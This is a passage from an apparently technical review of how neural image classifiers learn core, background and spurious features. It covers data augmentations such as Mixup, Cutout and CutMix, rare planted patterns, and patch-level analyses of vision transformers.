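All these remedies assume that the network relies on a feature because that feature predicts the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, show that a ReLU network can also learn background features that are equally common in every class. The network can then fail when the background changes, even though there was no spurious correlation.

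This happens because a ReLU neuron learns only from the inputs that activate it. Suppose an input is the sum of a core feature yv and a background feature u, whose strength is positive and has the same distribution in both classes. Every input of class +1 pushes a linear filter towards u and every input of class −1 pushes it equally away, so the pushes cancel. But a ReLU neuron that has begun to respond to class +1 is inactive on most inputs of class −1. Little then cancels the push towards u, and the neuron learns v and u together. Neurons for class −1 pick up u in the same way.

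A small example shows how this can cause errors. Suppose there are eight orthogonal background features, each with a strength between 0 and 0.5 and an average of 0.25. A neuron that is active only on class +1 learns each of them a quarter as fast as the core feature v. When its response to v is 1, the background adds 0.5 on an average training image of its class. If the eight features are absent from a new image, the response falls from 1.5 to 1, which is harmless. If they all have a strength of −0.5, the background contributes −1 and cancels the response to v. The neurons for the other class also stay inactive, so the network outputs zero.

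Balancing the groups would change nothing here, because the background is already unrelated to the label. When the background is reversed, a new last layer would not help either, because every neuron feeding into it outputs zero. Zhang and colleagues found that a network can fail on new kinds of data even when it is trained to reproduce the features of another network that handles that data well.

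The effect occurs only when the core feature and the background reach a neuron together. In the patch-wise network, grass that is equally common in both classes produces weight updates that cancel at the start of training. In deeper layers, where each patch combines information from a larger part of the picture, these updates may not cancel.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that research on robustness has to consider how networks learn as well as the correlations in their training data. The example also suggests a more practical measure, which is to use training images whose backgrounds vary equally in both directions within each class. This would remove the push towards u, because the push depends on the average strength of u in a class.

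## Augmentations that move, cut or mix patches

Practitioners rarely choose training images with evenly varied backgrounds, but they routinely alter the images they have, which is called data augmentation. The usual explanations for why it helps are that it supplies more data or teaches the network to ignore harmless changes such as a small shift. Shen and colleagues argue that it also changes which features the network learns first.

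### Making every view equally common

Their Theorem 4 uses the same data as Theorem 3, with one common core feature and many rare ones. The augmentation adds K − 1 altered copies of each image, where K is the number of core features. Each alteration rotates the features, so an image with the first feature yields one copy with the second, another with the third, and so on. The enlarged set has nK images and contains every feature exactly n times.

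Each feature now has a frequency of 1/K, and the cutoff frequency falls from σ^q/n to σ^q/(nK). The network therefore learns every feature before it memorises the images, if n is well above σ^q. In the example with 10,000 images and noise of length 5, a feature needed to appear in 125 images but appeared in only 100. After augmentation it appears in 10,000. By the theorem, the test error is close to zero at the end of training.

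The alterations must change the noise as well. In the proof, they rearrange the entries of the noise patch, so the noise in a copy is almost at right angles to the original noise, and memorising one doesn't help with the other. If all K copies kept the same noise, the network would memorise it as fast as before, and the condition would become n/K > σ^q. With 100 features, the 10,000 images would again be too few.

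The theorem also assumes an augmentation that can turn any view into any other. A horizontal flip turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no standard augmentation turns a brown cow into a black one.

A test on CIFAR-10 suggests that altered copies help even when there is only one per image. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on 25,000 original images and one fixed, altered copy of each. It did nearly as well as a network trained on 50,000 different photographs. One copy per image is probably too little to teach the network to ignore shifts in general.

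### Moving a row of pixels

Augmentation can also make a spurious feature harder to learn. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixel values to CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. They varied the share of training images with the row and tested a ResNet20 on images without it. Three kinds of training are compared:

- no augmentation, with the central 28 by 28 pixels of each image;
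- random cropping, which cuts a different 28-by-28 region in every epoch;
- moving only the row, by up to two pixels up or down in every epoch, and then taking the central region.

Random cropping moves the row of pixels, but it also moves the animal, so any improvement in accuracy could come from the network learning more about cats and dogs. Moving only the row leaves all other pixels unchanged, so if accuracy still improves, the network must have relied less on the row.

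Accuracy improved when the rows started at heights 15 and 16, which was unsurprising because the shifted positions overlapped between the classes. It also improved for heights 9 and 22, where the row stayed in the upper half for every cat and in the lower half for every dog. There, the cue was as informative as before but harder to learn. If the network treats each height as a separate feature, each of the five positions is a fifth as common and, by the growth law, takes about five times as long to learn. Random cropping sometimes improved accuracy more, which Shen and colleagues attribute to it also moving useful features.

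The patch-wise network can't reproduce this experiment, because it can't distinguish a high row from a low one. The result supports the general idea that augmentation slows the learning of a cue, but it doesn't test the theorem.

### Mixup and rare features

Mixup blends two training images into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and blends their labels with the same weights. A picture that is 70% car and 30% cat gets the label "70% car, 30% cat".

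In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) ask whether Mixup helps with features that no flip or crop can produce. In their data model, each class has a common feature and a rare feature (v and v′ for class 1), and a fraction ρ of images contain the rare one. A few patches hold feature noise of strength α, taken from either class's common feature, and the rest hold Gaussian noise. The network's activation is z².

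In this setting, ρ is about n^(−3/4), α is 1/n and the noise has length n^(1/4). For 10,000 images, and ignoring constants, ten images have a rare feature, the noise has length 10 and α is 0.0001. The cutoff for this activation is 100 images, so ordinary training memorises the ten. Theorem 4.1 gives a test error of at least ρ/2.01. Feature noise decides the outcome here because the network has learned the common features but has no useful response to v′. Even a trace of a common feature, at strength 0.0001, determines the prediction, and it favours the wrong class about half of the time.

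Theorem 4.2 states that Mixup brings the test error close to zero at some point in training. This happens because mixing can put both features of a class into one patch, λv + (1 − λ)v′. A filter that already responds to v then learns the whole patch, including the rare feature v′, so v′ no longer has to grow from its tiny starting value.

Mixing v′ with the other class's common feature u does little to undo this, because the effects nearly cancel. Early in training, a patch with more v′ than u pushes a filter one way along v′, and a patch with the mixing weights swapped pushes it equally far the other way, so the net push comes from mixtures within a class.

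The guaranteed response to v′ is small, about ρ times the response to v. With 10,000 images that is 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for the feature noise. Squaring these values gives a ratio of 100 to 1, so the network classifies correctly. But an off-class feature of strength 0.1, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's toy case, would easily outweigh the response to v′. The proof also requires more than n⁶ entries per patch, or 10^24 in this example.

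In a simulation by Zou and colleagues with 300 images, 10% of them with a rare feature, Mixup produced a much larger response to that feature than ordinary training. The response did not fall when they switched Mixup off halfway, which fits their proof that the benefit arises early. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained without other augmentation did better when they stopped Mixup after 125 of 200 epochs than when they kept it throughout. Mixup also worked about as well when the image and label weights differed, fixed at 0.7 and 0.8, which counts against the original explanation that it helps by making the network behave linearly between training images.

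### Mixup and the second view

Chidambaram and colleagues use the model of Allen-Zhu and Li, without random noise, to study Midpoint Mixup, which always mixes pairs of images in equal parts. Every training image contains both views of its class, and when one is stronger the other is weaker. They count a view as learned if the network still classifies images correctly after the other view has been blanked out. They prove that ordinary training learns exactly one view for almost all classes, while Midpoint Mixup learns both views for every class.

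A linear example shows why. Suppose an image has its first view at strength β and its second at 1 − β, and the network responds with 10 to the first view of every class and 0 to the second. A car picture with β = 0.9 gets a car score of 9, and a cat picture with β = 0.1 gets a cat score of 1. Both answers are right, so ordinary training has little left to correct. In an equal mixture of the two pictures, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5, so the network gives "car" a probability of 98%, while the label assigns it 50%. The error disappears for all pairs only if the score doesn't depend on β, which requires equal responses to both views. With equal mixing, the gradient towards learning the neglected view stays at least of order 1/k², where k is the number of classes, however far that view lags behind, whereas in ordinary training it shrinks as the gap widens.

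The advantage in these theorems appears when test images lack a view. Accuracy on images like the training images need not improve, because one view is enough to classify those. To test this, Chidambaram and colleagues attached a picture of a wrong class to each training image. They scaled the true image by a random factor between 0 and 1 and the attached one by one minus that factor, then left the attached one blank in testing. The table shows the test error of a ResNet-18.

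| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.55% | 27.77% | 69.28% |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.84% | 22.29% | 53.61% |
| Mixup with random weights | 9.66% | 18.52% | 53.42% |

Mixup clearly helps the network learn the true image alongside the cue. However, the scaling builds in the dependence between features that the theory requires. Blanking the cue is also a mild test, because a network that has learned both features does well without the cue but could still fail when the cue points to the wrong class.

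### Cutout and CutMix

Cutout blanks a random region of a training image and keeps the label. CutMix fills the region with the same region of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. *CutMix* (2019) introduced the second method as a way to make networks use the whole object and recognise it from partial views.

Oh and Yun (2024) compare Cutout and CutMix with ordinary training in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*. Each of their images has one patch with a core feature, one with strong noise, and several with weak background noise. The strong-noise patch also contains feature noise, a trace of the most common feature of one of the two classes. The network has one filter per class, and its activation is a smoothed ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs.

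With this nearly linear activation, a feature outpaces a noise patch roughly when it occurs in more images than the squared length of the noise. Oh and Yun assume three levels of frequency. Common features outpace all noise, rare features outpace only the background noise, and extremely rare features outpace neither. They prove the following:

- Ordinary training learns only the common features and guesses on the rest.
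- Cutout also learns the rare features.
- CutMix learns all the features, and its test error is close to zero at some point in training.

The result for ordinary training holds for any polynomial number of steps, whereas Shen and colleagues' Theorem 3 did not rule out that longer training might help.

Cutout works because it removes the strong noise from some copies. If it blanks two of eight patches, 21% of the copies keep the core feature and lose the strong-noise patch. The network can't fit these copies using the strong noise it has memorised, so it learns the rare feature next. It still doesn't learn extremely rare features, because at least four of the six background patches always remain and it memorises those first. Another quarter of the copies lose the core feature, and the network fits these by memorising noise alone.

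CutMix needs a different argument, since the responses no longer grow steadily. Suppose the network responds strongly only to a car's wheel. If four of eight patches come from the car picture, the label is half "car" whether or not the wheel is among them, but the score changes a lot. The loss is lowest when every patch from a car picture contributes the same amount to the score. Oh and Yun prove this and show that gradient descent gets close to the lowest loss. An extremely rare feature then contributes as much as a common one, which is enough to give the right answer on a new image, where the noise is unfamiliar. The benefit comes late in training, whereas Mixup's comes early.

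A network trained with CutMix also responds evenly to the noise in its training images, so it memorises more of that noise. Oh and Yun acknowledge that this could hurt performance on real data.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got test accuracies of 95.16% with ordinary training, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix, all with cropping and flipping. To see whether the gain came from rare features, they trained on a tenth of the images and looked up a published regularity score for each misclassified image, where low scores mark unusual images. The mean score fell from 0.687 with ordinary training to 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. This is weak support for the rare-feature explanation, because the differences are small and any method that corrects the easier errors leaves a harder set behind.

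### Removing features and mixing them

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) also uses Allen-Zhu and Li's model, and treats all these methods as combinations of two effects. Cropping, colour changes and Cutout sometimes remove one view of an object. Mixup weakens the image's own features and adds those of another image, while CutMix has both effects.

As in FixMatch, removal leaves some images with mainly the view that the network has not learned, so the network has to learn that view to fit them, but here the labels are the true ones. If the removed view's strength falls below 0.4, the theorem guarantees correct answers on single-view images.

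Mixing makes the network respond more strongly to the features it learns. In the original images, an image's own views exceed any off-class feature by at least 0.6. If mixing weakens those views by 0.2 and strengthens an off-class feature by 0.2, the minimum gap shrinks to 0.2, and the network needs responses three times as large to separate the classes as decisively. The larger responses help on images with extra random noise, but the theorem gives no improvement on ordinary test images.

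That conflicts with the two analyses of Mixup, in which mixing does teach missing features. The difference is partly due to an assumption in the 2025 paper. The paper rewrites the Mixup loss so that each mixture has a single label, and adjusts the random weights to match. If the original weights are uniform between 0 and 1, the labelled image has the smaller weight in a quarter of the relabelled mixtures. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the labelled image's features always remain stronger.

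The table shows the paper's test accuracies on CIFAR-100 for two standard image networks.

| Training | Effect | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 63.69% | 73.75% |
| Colour changes | Removal | 64.20% | 74.34% |
| Cutout | Removal | 66.86% | 77.60% |
| Random cropping | Removal | 69.27% | 77.83% |
| Mixup | Mixing | 67.41% | 75.55% |
| CutMix | Both | 71.53% | 79.24% |
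| Random cropping and Mixup | Both | 71.39% | 79.59% |

Methods with both effects do best, as the account predicts. But Mixup alone gains 3.7 percentage points with VGG-16 on ordinary test images, where the theorem does not guarantee a gain. The earlier analyses explain this gain more easily.

### Why pasted features are not feature noise

CutMix can paste a full-strength cat patch into a car picture, but this differs from feature noise because CutMix also changes the label. It gives part of the label to "cat", so training encourages the network to respond to the pasted cat's ear. With feature noise, a car picture containing a trace of cat is still labelled entirely "car", so any response to that trace counts as an error.

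When CutMix sets labels by area, a pasted patch still indicates its own class. Suppose CutMix pastes part of a cat picture into a car picture, and the pasted share is uniform between 0 and 1. A given cat patch is more likely to appear in a mixture that contains more of the cat picture, so the average label among mixtures containing that patch is about two-thirds "cat". If the label stayed "car" regardless of what CutMix pasted, those mixtures would push the network away from the cat feature.

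The label weights are often wrong for a single image, though. If the pasted region shows only the carpet behind a cat, the label still includes "cat" in proportion to the region's area. This encourages the network to treat carpet as a sign of cats, which matters if most cats in the training set sit on carpet.

### Do these methods protect against spurious patches?

None of the theorems on Mixup, Cutout or CutMix includes a cue that accompanies the label in most images. Oh and Yun's result suggests that CutMix could either increase or reduce the influence of such a cue. Suppose a bird fills two of eight patches and the background fills six. If the network responds about equally to every patch, the background outweighs the bird. This would hold even if the network's response to each background patch were only a little over a third of its response to each bird patch. But if the cue is a small,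 conspicuous mark in one patch that would otherwise dominate, responding about equally to every patch would let the bird's two patches outweigh it.

The best evidence for the harmful effect comes from *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021). It tests models on objects placed on new backgrounds, taken either from images of the same class or from random images. The gap in accuracy between the two measures reliance on the background. For MoCo v2, a method that learns features without labels, the gap was 20.6 percentage points. CutMix widened it to 22.4, and Mixup narrowed it slightly, to 20.2. On images with the object removed, CutMix raised accuracy from 44.9% to 48.0%, so the features contained more information about the background. A second method, BYOL, showed the same pattern with CutMix. Neither method trains its features on class labels, so these results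 don't directly test the argument about proportional labels.

Other results favour CutMix. *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (2024) trained networks on ordinary bird photographs and tested them on Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto different backgrounds. CutMix raised accuracy on waterbirds over land, the worst group, from 56.7% to 60.1%, and barely changed accuracy on landbirds over land. Because the networks were not trained on the Waterbirds training set, the test measures how well they classify birds in unfamiliar scenes, not whether CutMix weakens a learned cue.

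Evidence on small cues comes from security research. An attacker can plant a trigger patch in some training images so that the network learns to associate the patch with a chosen label. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) found that CutMix weakens such attacks because it cuts up the trigger. This fits the distinction between small and large cues but hardly proves it.

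CutMix also helps against adversarial attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), adding CutMix to training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack by 3.06 percentage points, while adding Mixup raised it by 0.91. This kind of robustness is weak evidence of how a model handles backgrounds.

*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) reports that plain Mixup did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. Selective versions, which choose which images to mix by class and background, did much better. But sampling the four combinations of class and background equally, without mixing, worked just as well, so the gain came from balancing the groups.

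Changes aimed at the cue have a clearer rationale because they directly lower the agreement rate p. For example, a program can paste each bird onto a new background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does this with a detector trained on only 287 roughly annotated images. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), similar changes slightly lowered accuracy on Waterbirds images with the usual backgrounds and raised it on images with the opposite ones, as expected if the network relies less on the background.

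Augmentations that break the link between a spurious cue and the label have to do so for every such cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) added a second cue to Waterbirds, a watermark that agreed with the label in 90% of training images. Swapping backgrounds lowered accuracy on the group tied to the watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on the group tied to the background from 91.9% to 86.2%. The loss factors suggest that when the network can no longer fit some images through the background, those images push it harder towards whatever else predicts the label, including the watermark.

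## Evidence from trained vision models

Most augmentation experiments study a cue chosen in advance, such as a background or a watermark. When a network trains on ordinary photographs, nobody knows beforehand which patches will matter. Researchers therefore remove parts of the input, add new ones, or examine the vectors inside the network. Similar results from these different methods can mean different things.

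In the deeper layers of some networks, the vector at a grass position in a car picture can encode "car" because the network has copied information there from the car. This is easy to confuse with feature noise or a spurious feature, but the network may not use the grass's appearance at all.

### Several views per class

The theory of missing views assumes that a class has several features, each sufficient to recognise it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-100 by withholding some of a network's internal information. They froze the early layers of a trained ResNet and treated their output as a new kind of image with many channels. Each channel gives one number per position, so a patch is the list of all the channels' numbers at one position. They then trained new upper layers on three versions of this input:

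- all the channels;
- one eighth of the channels, with a different eighth for each of eight networks;
- averages over groups of eight channels, with the same averages for all eight networks.

The table shows the mean accuracy of the single networks and the accuracy of the eight networks averaged together. The cut is the point where the frozen layers end.

| Network and cut | Single, all channels | Single, one eighth | Single, averaged | Ensemble, all channels | Ensemble, one eighth each | Ensemble, averaged |
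|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2, after block 1 | 76.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-28-2, after block 2 | 76.1% | 69.2% | 68.9% | 79.6% | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-28-10, after block 1 | 81.2% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-28-10, after block 2 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

With only 20 of the 160 channels after the first block, the wide network, ResNet-28-10, loses about one percentage point of accuracy. The narrow network loses more, but an ensemble whose members received different channels recovers most of the loss.

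The second row is the most informative. Both reduced inputs have eight numbers per position, and single networks do about equally well on them. But the ensemble reaches 78.2% when its members together receive all 64 channels, and only 72.9% when they all receive the same eight averages. Different channels must therefore contain different useful information that an ensemble can combine.

This only partly supports the assumption, because a channel does not correspond to a single view. Every channel covers the whole picture, so a network with an eighth of the channels still receives information from the wheels, headlights and windows. The early layers of a ResNet mostly detect simple patterns, and the new upper layers can probably detect a wheel from many different subsets of these patterns. The experiment shows that the information is redundant, but not that a wheel alone is enough to recognise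 a car.

Allen-Zhu and Li also show heatmaps for a few car pictures, in which ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks respond to different parts of the same car. This is closer to what the theory describes, but a few pictures cannot show how often a network misses a view. A stronger test would hide one part at a time in many photographs and check whether networks with different random starts fail when different parts are hidden.

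### A handful of planted images

The theory also predicts that a network learns a feature only if enough training images contain it. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest number of such images that has an effect. They used three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. They added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of one class (at most 1,000 for CIFAR-10) and trained a network on the modified set.

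Three of the patterns were small shapes of increasing strength, and three were random noise spread over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the change to an image ranged from 0.84 for the weakest small shape to 23.2 for the strongest noise pattern. The noise was drawn once and reused, so it was a recurring feature and not random noise in the sense of the patch models.

Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of the chosen class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, three planted images clearly raised this count on all three datasets, and sometimes one was enough. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, for example, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

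When the test images of other classes contained the pattern, accuracy began to drop noticeably at around 10 to 100 planted training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. This is a stronger effect than a shift in probability. However, some of the stronger patterns also lowered accuracy for networks trained without them, because they obscured the picture.

Three images seem far too few compared with the cutoff of 125 in the earlier example, but that cutoff was for a feature much shorter than the noise. By the same growth law, a feature of length β needs to appear in about

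(σ / β)^q

training images, where σ is the length of the noise. With σ = 5 and q = 3, a feature of length 1 needs 125 images, one of length 2.5 needs 8, and one of length 5 needs only one. At that point, learning the feature and memorising the image are the same thing. The patch theorems treat memorised noise as harmless because it never appears again, whereas Yang and colleagues deliberately put it into the test images.

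The results fit this dependence on length. The correlation between a pattern's length and its average effect was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. However, the longest patterns were also the most spread out, and the networks in the main experiments were trained with Adam, whose near-equal steps favour patches with many active entries. In a direct comparison, networks trained with Adam were slightly more susceptible than those trained with SGD, so length may not explain the whole effect.

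Small patterns were much harder for some networks to learn. When the strongest small pattern was planted in fewer than 100 images, only fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel, learned it. A small convolutional network needed somewhat more images. The larger convolutional networks, ResNets and VGG-16, did not learn the small patterns in these tests. So not every mark that appears in three photographs will mislead a modern network.

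#### Removing the planted images afterwards

Yang and colleagues tried two common shortcuts for removing the planted images' influence from trained networks, and after either one the networks responded to the strongest noise pattern about as much as before. One shortcut was to continue training for another 70 epochs without those images. The other was a formula that estimates how the weights would have differed if the images had never been there.

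The effect may not survive retraining from scratch, since networks trained without any planted images respond to the pattern less. Continued training probably fails to remove the effect because the network already fits the remaining images, and none of them contains the pattern, so nothing contradicts what the network has learned about it.

Weight decay and adding random noise to the training inputs both reduced the effect, often with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated it. Limiting the size of each gradient step helped only when it also lowered accuracy. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned the patterns despite the random shifts used in training.

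#### Natural backgrounds

Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic test on NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs with 60 object classes and six contexts, such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every training image with a given context except a few that all showed the same class. If the only autumn training images show aeroplanes, a network might label a bear in an autumn forest as an aeroplane.

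They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and counted such errors. Ten images were enough to increase the errors significantly in five of nine trials, so a context can mislead even a pretrained network after very few examples. But no training image showed any other class in that context, so the context always indicated the correct class. Ordinary photographs usually include counterexamples, and Shen and colleagues calculated that only the difference between classes drives the learning of a cue.

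### Class information at background positions

Convolutional networks mostly combine neighbouring patches, at least in their early layers. A vision transformer instead lets every patch exchange information with every other patch in each layer. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and updates all the tokens through attention. In attention, each token collects a weighted mixture of the others, and the network computes the weights from the tokens.

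Many vision transformers add a class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. It collects information from the patches, and a final layer reads the predicted class from it. One can then ask how similar each patch's final vector is to the class token. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, call this the patch score. For a patch vector x and a class token c, it is

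⟨x, c⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖c‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The highest score often falls outside the object. The table shows how often it falls inside a box drawn around the object. Shi and colleagues compare the ResNets' patches with the average of all patches, because these models have no class token.

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
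|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| Images without labels (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| Images paired with text (CLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% |

A grass position could have a high score either because the network uses the grass pixels as evidence for "car" or because it recognises the car and then stores the result at the grass position. The final vectors would look similar in both cases, so the patch score alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

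Shi and colleagues separated the two by masking patches in the input picture and running the network again. They used ViT-B/16, a standard transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, trained on ImageNet. Masking the highest-scoring patches, which were mostly background, did not reduce accuracy, even with up to 70% of the picture masked. At some masking levels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead reduced accuracy by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were masked.

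The network therefore did not need the pixels at most of the positions most similar to its class token. It recognised the object from other patches and stored class information in the background. Shi and colleagues call this a "shortcut" and write that the network relies on background patches. This is accurate about where the network stores the information, but their masking test suggests that the information does not come from the background pixels.

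The test does not rule out spurious cues. If grass fills most of a picture, masking may leave enough of it for a network that uses grass as a cue. Masking is also a mild test, because it removes a cue without making it misleading. The background could also matter a great deal for a few of the 1,000 classes without changing the average much.

#### How the information gets there

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern from the start of training. Over the whole run, the share of highest scores inside the box rose only from about 42% to 44%, while classification accuracy improved steadily. They attribute this to the label, which applies to the whole picture and so doesn't constrain where the network stores evidence, and to attention, which lets information travel from any position to any other.

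The experiments support both explanations, but accuracy fell in each. Using larger patches reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. It also raised the share of scores inside the box from 44% to 52% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. In a smaller transformer, restricting attention to nearby patches in every layer raised the share of scores inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8% and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Both changes also affect how well the network can process images in general.

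A gentler remedy changes only how the network forms its summary of the picture. For each entry of the summary vector, it averages the patches whose values change least under a smoothing operation, which tend to lie on the object. In a network trained on pictures with text, this raised a segmentation score, a measure of how well the patches trace the outlines of objects, from 10.7 to 75.9, but raised classification accuracy only from 55.8% to 56.2%. The misplaced information therefore seems to matter mostly for tasks that depend on location.

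Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, trace one route by which this information reaches the background. Patches collect information from each other and from the class token, which already summarises the picture. In DINOv2-L, a large transformer trained without labels, they followed background patches that received more attention from the class token in the final layer than any patch on the object did.

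These patches first attended heavily to the class token, which received 40% of their attention at the peak in layer 15. Their vectors became unusually long from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. A simplified calculation shows how repeatedly attending to the class token makes a patch resemble it. If every patch gives the class token at least a share ε of its attention, the largest relative difference between a patch and the class token is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2 in each layer. With ε = 0.4, ten layers would reduce the difference to at most about 11% of its original size.

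Ma and colleagues tested whether the reading causes the later changes by limiting the share of attention that any patch could give to the class token. The table shows the average vector length of the affected patches and of patches on the object, and the share of the class token's attention that the affected patches received.

| Limit | Length, affected patches | Length, object patches | Attention to affected patches |
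|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 28.6% |
| 30% | 354 | 55 | 24.7% |
| 20% | 289 | 55 | 21.6% |
| 10% | 173 | 53 | 13.9% |
| 0% | 124 | 51 | 11.5% |

The steady decline is good evidence that reading from the class token contributes to the effect. This reading can't be the only cause, because the affected patches remain more than twice as long as the others when they cannot read from the class token. Information can still reach them through other patches, which fits Shi and colleagues' results with restricted attention. The analysis in the table used only 100 images, but Ma and colleagues report broadly similar trends in two other large models.

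Blocking this route also improved the patch vectors of OpenCLIP, a network trained on pictures and text. Its segmentation score on one benchmark rose from 33.4 to 40.5 without any change to its weights. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the network relied less on backgrounds that accompany a class, and a network could produce a cleaner map of the object while still using grass to recognise cars.

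#### A different meaning of "spurious"

Research on these misplaced vectors sometimes calls them "spurious tokens", which invites confusion with spurious features. In *UniRefiner* by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a token is spurious if its vector does not describe the content at its own position, whether or not anything in the picture correlates with a label. They distinguish three kinds:

- tokens that stay almost the same for unrelated pictures;
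- tokens that describe the whole scene;
- tokens whose content has been overwritten by that of more distinctive patches.

By this definition, more than 40% of the tokens in EVA-CLIP-8B, a very large model trained on images and text, are spurious. This share depends on the thresholds chosen for each kind of token, and it does not measure how often the model relies on a misleading cue.

These results limit how far the patch models apply to deeper layers. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, nearly all patches contain only faint noise, but in a transformer's later layers, a patch of sky may carry strong evidence for the correct class. That evidence is not feature noise, because it supports the image's own class. Overwriting could create feature noise if a patch showing a car took on information from a cat beside it, but none of these measurements shows how often that happens.

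### Which input patches an ImageNet classifier uses

Testing whether a classifier relies on something outside the object requires changing the input and measuring the prediction. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this separately for each of the 196 patches into which a ViT-B/16 divides a picture. They remove the patch's token from the input sequence and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. Removing a token avoids the grey or black square that masking would leave, which might itself affect the prediction.

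Kang and colleagues' main score divides the largest fall caused by a patch outside the object's box by the largest fall caused by a patch inside it. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second score compares the average influence of the patches outside and inside. Their work builds on the distinction between core and non-core features used by Singla and Feizi (2021), who also looked for spurious correlations in individual ImageNet classes.

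They applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 pictures in which the object's box covered almost the whole picture. Three networks of the same design classified the rest. One had learned from labels, and the other two had first trained without labels, using DINO and MAE. All three were right on 26,317 pictures, and at least one was wrong on 12,458. The table shows the mean main score for pictures grouped by how many patches the object's box covers. The first number in each cell is for pictures all three networks classified correctly, and the second is for the others.

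| Patches in the box | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 / 1.63 | 0.64 / 1.47 | 0.86 / 1.38 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.37 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.40 |

On correctly classified pictures, the most influential patch usually lies on the object, and DINO has the lowest scores in every group. The three networks share an architecture, so the difference must come from how they were trained. This agrees with the patch theorems' general point that architecture and data alone do not determine which features a network uses.

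Kang and colleagues also conclude that networks rely more on features outside the object in misclassified pictures. The table supports this for small objects but not in general. For objects that cover more than 80 patches, the network trained with labels and the one trained with MAE score lower on the harder pictures. When all sizes are combined, the average-based score also falls, from 0.54 to 0.51 for the network trained with labels and from 0.61 to 0.49 for the one trained with MAE.

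Small objects score high partly because their boxes cover few patches. If a box covers 20 patches, 176 lie outside it, and the largest of 176 values tends to exceed the largest of 20 even if the influence is spread at random. The average-based score, by contrast, is lowest for the smallest objects on correctly classified pictures, at 0.37 for the network trained on labels.

#### What the high scores reveal

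The evidence is clearer in several individual pictures, where the most influential patches covered a watermark, a spurious feature in the strict sense, instead of the object. In sports pictures, networks often focused on the people rather than the ball. On correctly classified pictures, the network trained on labels had its highest mean scores for the classes "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35).

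A high score does not prove a mistake. For the space bar, the box surrounds only the bar, but a long piece of plastic is hard to identify without the keys around it. ImageNet also has separate classes for a computer keyboard and a typewriter keyboard, whose pictures are nearly identical. Kang and colleagues acknowledge such cases, along with boxes that miss part of the object. Replacing the boxes with exact outlines usually changed the scores by less than 0.05, so imprecise box edges are not the main problem.

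The method can also make the opposite error and miss a cue the network uses, because it removes only one patch at a time. If the network uses grass as a cue and grass covers 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and the prediction may barely change. The method is therefore better at finding a compact cue, such as a watermark, than a uniform background. Removing all the grass at once, or replacing it with water, would be a better test of whether the network uses it.

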